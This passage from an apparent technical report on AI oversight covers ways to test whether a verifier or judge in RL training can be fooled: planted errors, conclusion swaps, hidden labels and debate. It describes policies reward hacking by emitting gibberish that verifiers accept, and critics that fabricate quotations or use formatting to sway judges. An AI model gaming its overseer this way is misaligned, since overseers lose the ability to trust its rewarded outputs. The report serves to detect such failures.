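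Wrong answers from the current policy are the most relevant to its reward, and Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier on the policy's own outputs, but these wrong answers become scarce as the policy improves. If the policy is 95% accurate, collecting 290 wrong answers takes about 5,800 samples, and most of the wrong answers will probably come from the hardest problems. The correct answers should come from the same problems, because pooling easy and hard problems can inflate J, as in the earlier example. The planted answers also change from one checkpoint to the next, so a higher acceptance rate could mean either a worse overseer or subtler mistakes. They also can't reveal a weakness the policy hasn't found yet.

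A model trained to be convincingly wrong, like the sneaky provers in the previous section, can be used to search for such weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues found that the provers' early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had subtler flaws. These wrong answers cover only the weaknesses that the prover found within its training budget, against the particular overseer it trained on. They may also share a style that gives them away. The rate at which the overseer accepts them probably overstates how often the current policy's mistakes get through, since the policy has not been trained to produce convincing wrong answers. They are still worth including because, as Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey, the harm done by a verifier's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

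The choice of planted errors can matter as much as the choice of judge. Eleven of Mahmud's twelve reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), two LLM judges found only 61.8% and 57.7% of 553 faults planted in the evidence for research claims, although a conventional program found them all. *EngTrace* tested four judges on 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule, and each judge labelled at most about a third of them as errors. A rejection rate of 80% is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and is most useful for comparing checkpoints on the same planted errors.

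If every planted error is easy to catch, the overseer can get considerably worse before its score drops. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes grading planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and putting them in separate copies of the same scientific papers. Testing with all three grades at each checkpoint could show an overseer starting to miss the subtle errors first.

### How a fixed set of plants can mislead

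An overseer can keep scoring well on a fixed set of answers long after the policy has learned to fool it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small verifier to compare mathematical answers with a reference answer. After fine-tuning, the verifier accepted 62% of the correct answers in a fixed labelled set, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. They then froze the verifier and used it alongside a rule-based checker to train a policy.

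After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers did not. The policy had learned to output either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, and the verifier accepted these outputs. Repeating the original test then would have given the same good result as before training, because neither the verifier nor the test had changed. A co-trained overseer's score on a fixed test set could change, but a set with no such outputs would still not test whether the overseer accepts them.

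Huang and colleagues then planted wrong answers that used the two exploits and other tricks, such as opening with a claim that the answer is correct. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers that opened this way, compared with 21.7% for the original model, so training had made the verifier weaker here while improving its score on ordinary answers. Planted answers can also expose a weakness before it shows up in the reward. The original model accepted 23.6% of answers made up of empty symbols, even though a policy trained against it had shown no sign of exploiting this, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was not strong enough to do so.

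A sensible design uses one fixed set of planted wrong answers to compare checkpoints and a second set that the experimenter refreshes from the current policy. Newly found exploits can go into the second set without changing the one used for comparison.

### Keeping the plants secret

If the overseer trains on the planted wrong answers, it can learn to reject those particular answers, and the test will then measure memorization. Even if the plants are kept out of training, an overseer that has trained on the same problems may have memorized the correct answers and reject a plant without checking the working. The plants therefore need a set of problems that neither the overseer nor the policy has seen, even when the two models train on separate problems, as in Kirchner and colleagues' game.

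The planted wrong answers must also look like ordinary answers from the current policy. An overseer that has come to defer to the policy because of the policy's good record has less reason to do so when an answer's style is unfamiliar. It may then check the planted answer itself and reject it, passing the test even though it accepts the policy's real mistakes.

Length, formatting and awkward joins can all reveal that an answer was planted. In one edit, Taşaltı and colleagues removed the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the correct final answer, which left a visible gap. Acceptance fell by only 3 to 8 points, and they treat even that as an upper bound on the effect of the missing reasoning. An experimenter could check for such clues by training a simple classifier to separate planted answers from the policy's ordinary ones, using features such as length and punctuation. If the classifier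 does much better than chance, the overseer could probably tell them apart too. Asking the policy to rewrite the planted answers in its own style might help, but the experimenter would have to check them again in case the policy had corrected the mistakes.

### How many plants?

Suppose an overseer rejects 80% of plants at one checkpoint, and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 70% at a later one. With separate plants at each checkpoint, the number needed is approximately:

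n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30] / (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290 per checkpoint

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 planted answers per checkpoint, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

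A change in J takes more samples to detect, because the estimate of J also includes the uncertainty in the true-acceptance rate. If the overseer accepts 90% of correct answers at both checkpoints, detecting the same 10-point change in J takes about 430 planted wrong answers and 430 correct answers per checkpoint.

These numbers assume that the plants are independent. Near-copies of a few errors are much weaker evidence about an overseer than the same number of different errors. In *trajectory-judge*, the 50 altered replies used only four invented sentences. A judge that could see the agent's steps caught all 8 replies containing one of these sentences but only 1 of the 42 containing the other three, so its overall catch rate of 18% depended almost entirely on how often that one sentence appeared.

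Using the same plants at both checkpoints makes the comparison more sensitive. Plants vary in difficulty, which adds noise when the two checkpoints judge different sets. With the same set, the experimenter can look only at the plants whose verdict changed, and use McNemar's test to check whether significantly more verdicts changed in one direction than in the other. Mahmud and Taşaltı et al. both use this test for paired comparisons.

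For example, suppose an overseer rejects 88 of 110 plants at the first checkpoint and 77 of the same plants at the second. It now accepts 13 that it rejected before, and rejects 2 that it accepted before. A test that treats the two sets of verdicts as unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the fall could easily be chance. McNemar's exact test, which compares the two verdicts on each plant, gives 0.007. With this pattern of changes, reusing the same plants takes about 110 for 80% power, while using separate sets takes 290 at each checkpoint. Reusing plants has no such advantage if the verdicts at the two checkpoints are unrelated.

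Testing twenty checkpoints at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average, even if the overseer never changes. The experimenter should either correct for the number of tests or repeat a worrying result with newly planted wrong answers.

### Planted errors in court

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight language models use material from subordinates when they play a senior role. The models were not trained during the experiment. In one task, each model played the judge in 120 real US Supreme Court cases and wrote a ruling. The researchers changed one procedural fact in one lawyer's argument, most often what the lower court had decided, and left the correct fact in the case record. They ran every case twice, once with the error in the winning side's argument and once with it in the losing side's.

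The judges adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9% (95% interval 2.0% to 3.9%). Xie and colleagues had set 20% in advance as the threshold for a substantive failure. Because many rulings concern the same case, the 3,832 rulings carry about as much information as 1,200 independent ones, which makes the interval almost twice as wide as it would be if every ruling were independent.

Even 2.9% may be too high, because another language model classified the rulings, and when three people labelled a sample, their majority agreed with only 5 of its 15 adoption labels and found no adoptions it had missed. Searching for set phrases instead would have produced a count of 396 adoptions, mostly because it would have included rulings that quoted the error to reject it.

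Each model ran with two prompts, one that plainly described its role and one that listed its duties, including evaluating arguments by "legal merit and record evidence". The list raised the share of rulings that explicitly corrected the lawyer from 0.09 to 0.25, but it did not change how often the judges adopted the error. Claude Opus 5's share of explicit corrections rose from 0.53 to 0.84, while the shares for two of the other models did not change. Across both prompts, 78% of rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning the lawyer's mistake.

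The 2.9% is not directly comparable to an overseer's false-acceptance rate, because a ruling does not accept or reject one lawyer's answer. If a policy lost reward only when the judge pointed out its error, most of these errors would not have reduced its reward. Every version of a case also contained a planted error, so the experiment has no error-free control to show how often a judge would "correct" a lawyer who was right.

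Xie and colleagues also caution that the low adoption rate does not show that the judges checked the record, because they may have recalled the cases. Invented cases would remove that possibility. The same problem arises when an overseer rejects a planted answer to a familiar mathematics problem, since it may have found the mistake in the working or already known the answer.

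## Does the verdict change when only the policy's conclusion is swapped?

Conclusion swaps can help show whether an overseer that rejects a wrong answer found the mistake in the working, detected that the working and the answer disagree, or relied on its knowledge of the right answer. The experimenter takes a response to a problem with a known answer, changes the conclusion or the argument for it, and records whether the verdict changes. Every overseer in the experiments below was frozen, so applying their results to a co-trained overseer is an inference.

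### Three ways to make a swap

Suppose a coat costs $40 after a 20% discount, and the policy has to work out the original price. In the correct argument, the policy divides $40 by 0.8 and gets $50. A common mistake is to add 20% of $40, which gives $48.

The easiest swap changes only the final answer. For example, the reasoning still leads to $50, but the stated answer is now $48.

The experimenter can instead have the policy argue for $48, with the same length limit and number of attempts it had for $50. This produces a complete response much like a real mistake, but most of the wording changes along with the conclusion.

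One can also keep the answer and replace the argument, for example by attaching the argument for $48 to the answer $50. This shows whether the overseer requires the argument to lead to the answer.

### What four ideal overseers would accept

The swaps fill in a two-by-two design, in which the answer is correct or wrong and the argument supports that answer or doesn't. An argument supports an answer if it leads to that answer when taken at face value, even if one of its steps is false. The table gives the verdicts of four ideal overseers.

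| Answer | Argument leads to | Defers to the policy | Solves the problem itself | Checks that answer and argument match | Checks every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ($50) | $50 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Correct ($50) | $48 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Wrong ($48) | $48 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Wrong ($48) | $50 | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

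The overseer that solves the problem on its own does not use the argument. The one that checks every step also checks whether the stated answer follows from the working, so it accepts only the first response.

All four overseers accept the original correct response, so a single swap can only divide them into two groups. Only the overseer that defers accepts the response when its answer is edited to $48. Re-arguing for $48 separates the two that solve the problem or check the steps from the two that do neither. Replacing the argument for $50 separates the two that read the argument from the two that don't. Re-arguing and replacement together distinguish all four, because each overseer gives a different pair of verdicts in the middle two rows.

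Editing the answer is the easiest swap to make, but an overseer that only checks whether the argument leads to the stated answer would reject every edited answer. It would still accept the policy's ordinary mistakes, because their arguments usually do lead to the stated answer. Its J would be 1 on the edited answers and 0 on the policy's own, where it would constrain the policy no better than an overseer that defers.

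Real overseers probably mix these strategies. Suppose an overseer accepts every correct answer with its own argument, 30% of correct answers with the wrong argument, 55% of wrong answers with a supporting argument, and 20% of edited wrong answers. If it follows one of the four strategies on each response, it defers on 20% of them, since only a deferring overseer accepts an edited wrong answer. It solves the problem itself on 30 − 20 = 10%, checks only that the answer matches the argument on 55 − 20 = 35%, and checks the argument's steps on the remaining 35%. Its J on ordinary responses is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, which equals the combined share of responses where it solves the problem or checks the steps.

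These shares measure deference only if the overseer misses mismatches because it defers to the policy. An overseer may also miss them because it skims, and one that approves everything looks the same as one that defers. To distinguish blanket approval from deference, the experimenter has to vary the apparent source of the same response.

Co-training could also affect the rows differently. An overseer that learns only from the policy's own responses will rarely see an answer that doesn't match its argument, so training puts little pressure on how it handles such cases. It might keep rejecting edited answers long after it has started accepting the policy's real mistakes.

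The table leaves out correct answers reached by faulty steps, which *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents in olympiad mathematics. An overseer that checks every step would reject these answers, and each rejection would count as an error in J, even if the developer wanted sound reasoning. *C2-Faith* (2026) describes a more direct way to test step-checking, by altering one step and running the judge again with the original step as a control. In a separate task, the judge must find the first faulty step, which is harder to guess.

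### How much the argument matters

Some reward models seem to check for consistency more than correctness. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied small open models that score mathematical solutions. Removing the question changed the scores less than replacing its numbers with random ones. A solution is still consistent with itself when the question is missing, but it conflicts with a question whose numbers have changed.

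Xu and colleagues also had one reward model choose the best of 16 solutions. Averaged over four benchmarks, the chosen solutions were correct 66.5% of the time when the reward model was given the question and 66.1% when it wasn't. This is a weak test of the reward model's understanding, because both results are only slightly better than the policy's own 64.4%, and because a full solution tends to repeat much of the question.

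Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, kept the answers fixed and either showed or hid the reasoning behind them. Ten judges assessed Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, and only 23.2% of those answers were correct. The paper defines "overconfidence" as the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, but reports it as a share of all answers. Dividing the reported figures by the proportion of wrong answers gives the false-acceptance rates below.

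| Judge | Reasoning | True-acceptance rate | False-acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | Hidden | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| | Shown | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Hidden | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| | Shown | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hidden | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| | Shown | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

When the weakest of these judges could read the argument, it lost most of its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Claude became much stricter, which raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong. But its J fell because it also rejected many more correct answers.

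An overseer that solved each problem itself would have given the same verdicts in both conditions. Tu and colleagues also inserted irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. None of the four ideal overseers would react to such facts, so fluency probably influences verdicts too.

### Other reasons for a changed verdict

An overseer may reject an edited answer only because it contradicts the argument. The experimenter can check for this by making the opposite edit, which takes a response that argues for $48 and changes its stated answer to $50. An overseer that rejects both edited responses is reacting to the mismatch. One that rejects $48 and accepts $50 can probably identify the correct answer.

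Having the policy re-argue for the swapped answer avoids the contradiction, but the new argument may be weaker because a false answer is harder to defend. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that models were often more persuasive when they argued for the truth. They add that honesty training may have made it harder for models to argue for a wrong answer. An overseer that rejects a weak argument for $48 might accept a better one, and reinforcement learning would push the policy to find it. The swap can therefore make the overseer look more robust than it will be later in training.

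The arguments for the two sides can differ in quality even when both get the same number of words and attempts. One way to check whether this affects the verdict is to include problems that the policy gets wrong on its own and have it argue both sides of those too. If the overseer tends to accept whichever answer the policy gives on its own, right or wrong, it is probably responding more to the quality of the argument than to whether the answer is true.

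The swapped answer may also be so implausible that the overseer can reject it without reading the argument. For example, a coat that costs $40 after a discount can't have had an original price of $30. Wrong answers that the policy has given to the same problem are a better choice. The experimenter can also show the overseer each answer without an argument and count how many it rejects.

An evaluator can sometimes change the question and leave the whole response alone. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* pairs an answer that cites an old technical standard with a question about a date either before or after a newer standard replaced it. The answer is correct for the earlier date and wrong for the later one, so a difference in wording or effort can't explain a changed verdict. In a pilot, one open model objected to almost every citation of an old standard whatever the date, so it would have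 looked excellent on catch rate alone. This approach works less well when the response repeats details of the question, because changing the question then creates a mismatch between them.

### Swapping the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran a related experiment that shows how much prior knowledge and plausibility can matter. They swapped the reference answer the judge was told to grade against, not the policy's conclusion. For each factual question, they prepared one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched a false replacement, then paired each candidate with each reference. A judge that followed its instructions would accept whichever candidate matched the reference it was given.

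The team tested thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four sets of questions. Accuracy fell most on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same general type, from 96.0% to 36.2% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 98.5% to 49.8% for GPT-4o. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 50%, so Llama-3.3-70B must sometimes have accepted the original answer even though it contradicted the reference.

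When the false reference agreed with the judge's own mistaken belief, the drop almost disappeared. This supports the explanation Lee and colleagues favour, that judges override the reference when it conflicts with their own beliefs. They call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, which seems too strong because GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points.

The drops were usually much smaller with plausible replacements than with random ones. In one example, the random replacement for the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon was someone who wasn't a footballer, while the plausible one was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. On the science questions, Llama's drop shrank from 59.8 points to 13.2 when the replacements were plausible.

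A conclusion swap should therefore use plausible wrong answers and include at least some problems that the overseer can't solve unaided. Otherwise the test may measure only the overseer's prior knowledge. The size of the drops in this experiment doesn't carry over to a conclusion swap, because ignoring a false reference was an error here, whereas an overseer should use its own knowledge to reject a policy's false conclusion.

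The results also don't show that judges generally trust their own knowledge over what they are given. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, GPT-5.5 caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when it had only the documents, but 9 when an incomplete record listed the same standards as still in force.

### Assigning the policy a side

Debate researchers were already using a method called consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer and a weaker judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the method to 2023 work by Julian Michael and colleagues, which used human judges. Many of those judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

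Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested consultancy on nine tasks, with 128 two-option questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the consultant and argued twice on every question, once for each answer. The judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, and each chose an answer after three rounds. The researchers did not train the consultant or the judges during the experiment.

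Because the consultant argues for the correct and the wrong answer equally often, the judge's accuracy gives J directly:

accuracy = [true-acceptance rate + (1 − false-acceptance rate)] / 2 = (1 + J) / 2

A judge that always agrees with the consultant is right 50% of the time and has a J of zero. A judge that is right 70% of the time has a J of 0.40.

Judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate, where two models argue for opposite answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, since half the time the judge hears only the wrong side. That is a reasonable objection to using it as a baseline for debate, but an overseer in ordinary training also hears only one side and has to cope when that side is wrong.

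The team also had the consultant argue for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions where it had the same information as the judge. The judges were about equally likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong.

Judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest that the consultant's own mistakes came on harder questions. If so, assigning sides on every question overestimates how well an overseer handles a policy's real mistakes. The experimenter can use the same runs to report J separately for the questions the policy gets wrong.

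Stronger consultants may also be harder to judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. That study compared different consultants, so it only suggests what might happen as a single policy improves in training.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, turned the comparison between assigned sides into a measure of incentive. The agent score difference (ASD) compares what a policy earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

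ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the policy argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the policy argues for that one. The two numbers come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. A positive value means that the policy gets a higher reward for arguing for the truth, and zero means that the reward is the same either way.

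Judge accuracy can be high even when the policy has no incentive to be truthful. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the policy chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a judge under OpenTrust would be right just as often. Because the judge would believe either answer, p(true) and p(false) would both be 1, and ASD would be zero. The judge's accuracy would depend entirely on the policy's existing honesty and would collapse if the policy started choosing wrong answers.

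Because ASD uses a logarithm, the same score can correspond to different gains in reward. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.06 also give an ASD of 0.29, but the policy would gain only 0.02 by telling the truth, compared with 0.20 in the earlier example. In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on the Brier score, a squared-error measure that avoids infinite values. As printed, their formula simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)]. Half of this version is therefore the gap in expected reward when the judge's probability is the reward. J measures the same gap for accept-or-reject verdicts.

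The tests covered several arrangements on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 as the policies. The last column assumes the published scores follow the printed formula.

| Arrangement | ASD, Brier version | Implied reward gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge decides without hearing an argument | 1.235 | 0.62 |
| Judge reads one argument for an assigned answer | 1.229 | 0.61 |
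| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Of these setups, the one where the judge reads a single argument is closest to the training loop in this report. It gave the policy almost the same incentive as a judge that saw no argument, so most of the incentive may have come from what the judge could work out by itself. That part of the incentive would disappear on problems too hard for the judge.

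Consultancy did far worse, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the policy made the judge easier to manipulate. But they also gave the policies different instructions. They told the consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, and told the policies writing a single argument that an opponent would argue the other side. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questioning from that of the instructions.

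ASD also depends on how well current models can imitate a dishonest policy when asked to. An average can hide questions on which lying earns a higher reward, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well. Suppose the reward gap is 0.50 on 90 questions and −0.30 on the other 10. The average of 0.42 looks good, but GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it would still train the policy to give the wrong answer on those 10.

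## Do the overseer's verdicts agree with labels kept out of training?

Hidden labels, unlike planted answers and conclusion swaps, test an overseer on the answers the policy actually gives. At each checkpoint, the experimenter samples the policy's answers to problems with hidden labels and counts how many of the correct answers and how many of the wrong ones the overseer accepts.

### Keeping a label hidden

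A label is hidden only if it has influenced neither the policy nor the overseer. Neither can have trained on it or, for planted answers, on the problem it belongs to. People can also leak a label by using it to choose a checkpoint, adjust the overseer's prompt or set the acceptance threshold. These choices favour whatever happens to score well on that label, so the score becomes too optimistic.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an extreme example. One model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the system kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a reference set. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than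 the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, and the system adopted the empty rubric. Nobody had trained a model on the reference ratings, but using them to select instructions still produced a judge that couldn't tell good code from bad.

Wahi also plants test cases that no system can pass without access to the answers, so a perfect score reveals a leak. An experimenter could similarly store a few deliberately false labels among the hidden ones. If the overseer's verdicts match the false labels more often than its usual error rate predicts, the overseer has probably had access to the hidden labels.

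Labels that the policy never saw but the overseer trained on are weaker evidence, because the overseer may have memorized them. A high J on such labels is therefore little evidence of how the overseer would judge a new problem. A low J is still a bad sign, because it means the overseer can't reproduce even the labels it was trained on.

Testing an overseer on new problems can still overstate its accuracy if the wrong answers resemble those in its training data. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes tests of a trained verifier on wrong software patches for a fixed set of programming issues. The verifier rejected 91% of patches with familiar kinds of error, 84% of those with kinds left out of its training, 79% of those from a generator that had supplied no training data, and 74% of those with natural mistakes by independent systems. The false-acceptance rate therefore nearly tripled,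 from 9% to 26%.

### Why agreement misleads

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 problems with hidden labels and gets 900 right. The overseer accepts 98% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The overseer agrees with the labels on 882 + 20 = 902 answers, or 90.2%. An overseer that accepted everything would agree on 90.0%, so both look good and nearly the same when judged by agreement. J is 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 for the actual overseer, which constrains the policy a little, and zero for one that accepts everything, which doesn't constrain it at all.

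The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also exposes the problem. Writing TP for correct answers accepted, FN for correct answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and TN for wrong answers rejected, its formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the table above, this gives

(882 × 20 − 80 × 18) / √(962 × 900 × 100 × 38) ≈ 0.28

For an overseer that accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the usual convention is to call the result zero.

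MCC is higher than J here because it also reflects how often each kind of verdict is correct. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) gives MCC, for a better-than-chance overseer, as the geometric mean of J and markedness. Markedness is the share of accepted answers that are correct, plus the share of rejected answers that are wrong, minus 1. In the example, markedness is 0.917 + 0.526 − 1 = 0.443, so MCC is the square root of 0.18 × 0.443, or 0.28.

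Markedness depends on how often the policy is right, so MCC does too. With a true-acceptance rate of 0.90 and a false-acceptance rate of 0.30, J is always 0.60, but MCC is 0.61 when half the answers are correct, 0.58 when 80% are, and 0.39 when 95% are. Someone who watched only MCC might conclude that the overseer had got worse when the policy had improved.

Choosing an overseer by accuracy can even lead to the wrong choice. In *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Judge B was more accurate (90% against 85%) but had a lower J (0.49 against 0.61).

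A large set of hidden labels may also include few wrong answers. In the example, the 95% interval for J runs from about 0.10 to 0.26 despite the 1,000 labels, because the false-acceptance rate rests on only 100 answers. Labeling mistakes also matter more when wrong answers are few. Suppose a better overseer accepts 98% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.88. If a random 2% of the labels are mistaken, 18 correct answers end up in the small group marked wrong. The overseer accepts nearly all of them, so its measured J falls to 0.74.

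### The gap between acceptance and accuracy

A simpler check compares the share of answers the overseer accepts with the share that are correct. Accepted answers include some wrong ones, and correct answers include some that the overseer rejects. The correct answers that it accepts count towards both totals, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

acceptance − accuracy = (share wrong × false-acceptance rate) − (share correct × false-rejection rate)

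The false-rejection rate is 1 minus the true-acceptance rate. In the example, the gap is 0.10 × 0.80 − 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.062, which equals the acceptance rate of 0.962 minus the accuracy of 0.900.

The overseer accepts four out of five wrong answers, but the gap is only six points. The gap can never be larger than the share of wrong answers, so if the policy is right 98% of the time, an overseer that accepts everything has a gap of only two points. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) derives the same limit for a model trained on its own verdicts. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers can also cancel out. An overseer that accepted a random 90% of the answers in the example would have a gap of zero and a J of zero.

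A large gap is more informative. Dividing it by the share of wrong answers gives a minimum for the false-acceptance rate. In the example, that minimum is 0.062/0.10 = 0.62.

The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can also change when the overseer stays the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that acceptance overstates accuracy when the policy is weak and understates it when the policy is strong. With a false-acceptance rate of 0.30 and a false-rejection rate of 0.10, the gap is zero at an accuracy of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. As the policy's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the gap goes from +0.10 to −0.06, even though J stays at 0.60.

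Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a standard correction to recover the policy's accuracy from the acceptance rate:

accuracy = (acceptance − false-acceptance rate) / J

This lets a small labelled sample support an estimate for a much larger unlabelled one. In the example, it correctly gives (0.962 − 0.80)/0.18 = 0.90. But dividing by a small J magnifies errors. If the true-acceptance rate in the labelled sample had been 1.00 instead of 0.98, the estimate would have been 0.81.

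The correction is riskier when the labels come from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose an overseer at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The policy then learns to write more convincing mistakes, so the false-acceptance rate doubles to 60%, while the policy's accuracy stays at 80%. The overall acceptance rate rises from 78% to 84%, and correcting it with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when comparing two different models. Using one model's error rates to correct both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The experimenter therefore needs fresh labelled answers from every checkpoint.

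Trends in acceptance and accuracy can still reveal a problem. Collot and colleagues explain that when a judge has fixed error rates, the difference it measures is the true difference in accuracy multiplied by J. If J is positive and the error rates don't change, acceptance and accuracy must rise or fall together, so if acceptance rises while accuracy falls, the overseer's error rates on the policy's answers must have changed.

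### A frozen judge, with and without debate

Kenton and colleagues saw acceptance and accuracy move in opposite directions when they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy against the weaker, frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They randomly split their mathematics problems in half for training and validation. In the runs rewarded by the judge, they used the answer key only for measurement.

In the baseline, the judge read only the policy's solution. In the debate version, the policy model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted the answer, the solution earned 0.75 and the critique earned 0.25. The critic therefore trained alongside the policy, but the judge was the overseer because its verdict set the reward.

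The team defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC. In the baseline, MCC fell steadily on the validation problems, and reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

The rise in the policy's accuracy is unlikely to explain the baseline's fall in MCC. For an overseer with the rates of 0.90 and 0.30 used above, a rise from 65% to 73% would lower MCC by only about 0.01. Since the judge was frozen, the fall must come from changes in the policy's answers. With a co-trained judge, the same fall could also come from changes in the judge, and telling the two causes apart would require testing saved judges on answers from saved policies.

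| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy | Runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | 0.726 | 3 |
| Judge with debate | 0.747 | 4 |
| Answer key | 0.773 | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers, a modest gain of two percentage points. Accuracy also didn't decline, which is the more useful result because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

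Kenton and colleagues used the validation labels to find each run's peak, so the peak figures don't meet the strict standard for hidden labels and are slightly optimistic, although the team treated every run the same way. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions, so slower learning could account for some of the delay in reward hacking.

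Their results also show why labels need to be held back as well as problems. When the judge supplied the reward, validation reward stayed close to training reward, much closer than when the answer key supplied it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, so a trick learned on one problem works on others. A developer who checked only the judge's scores on new problems would have seen a policy that appeared to generalize well.

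Debate introduced its own way to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. Because the judge was rejecting nearly every answer, its J must have been close to zero. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

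Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems and to use bold type and capital letters. Against a weakened judge that could not reason at length, it invented quotations from the solution. The weakened judge's MCC held up best when the policy could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. An inability to recognize correct answers doesn't seem to explain the critic's tactics. In a separate experiment, the critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the team rewarded it for correct classifications. When they rewarded it for persuading the frozen judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

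### A stronger judge in place of the truth

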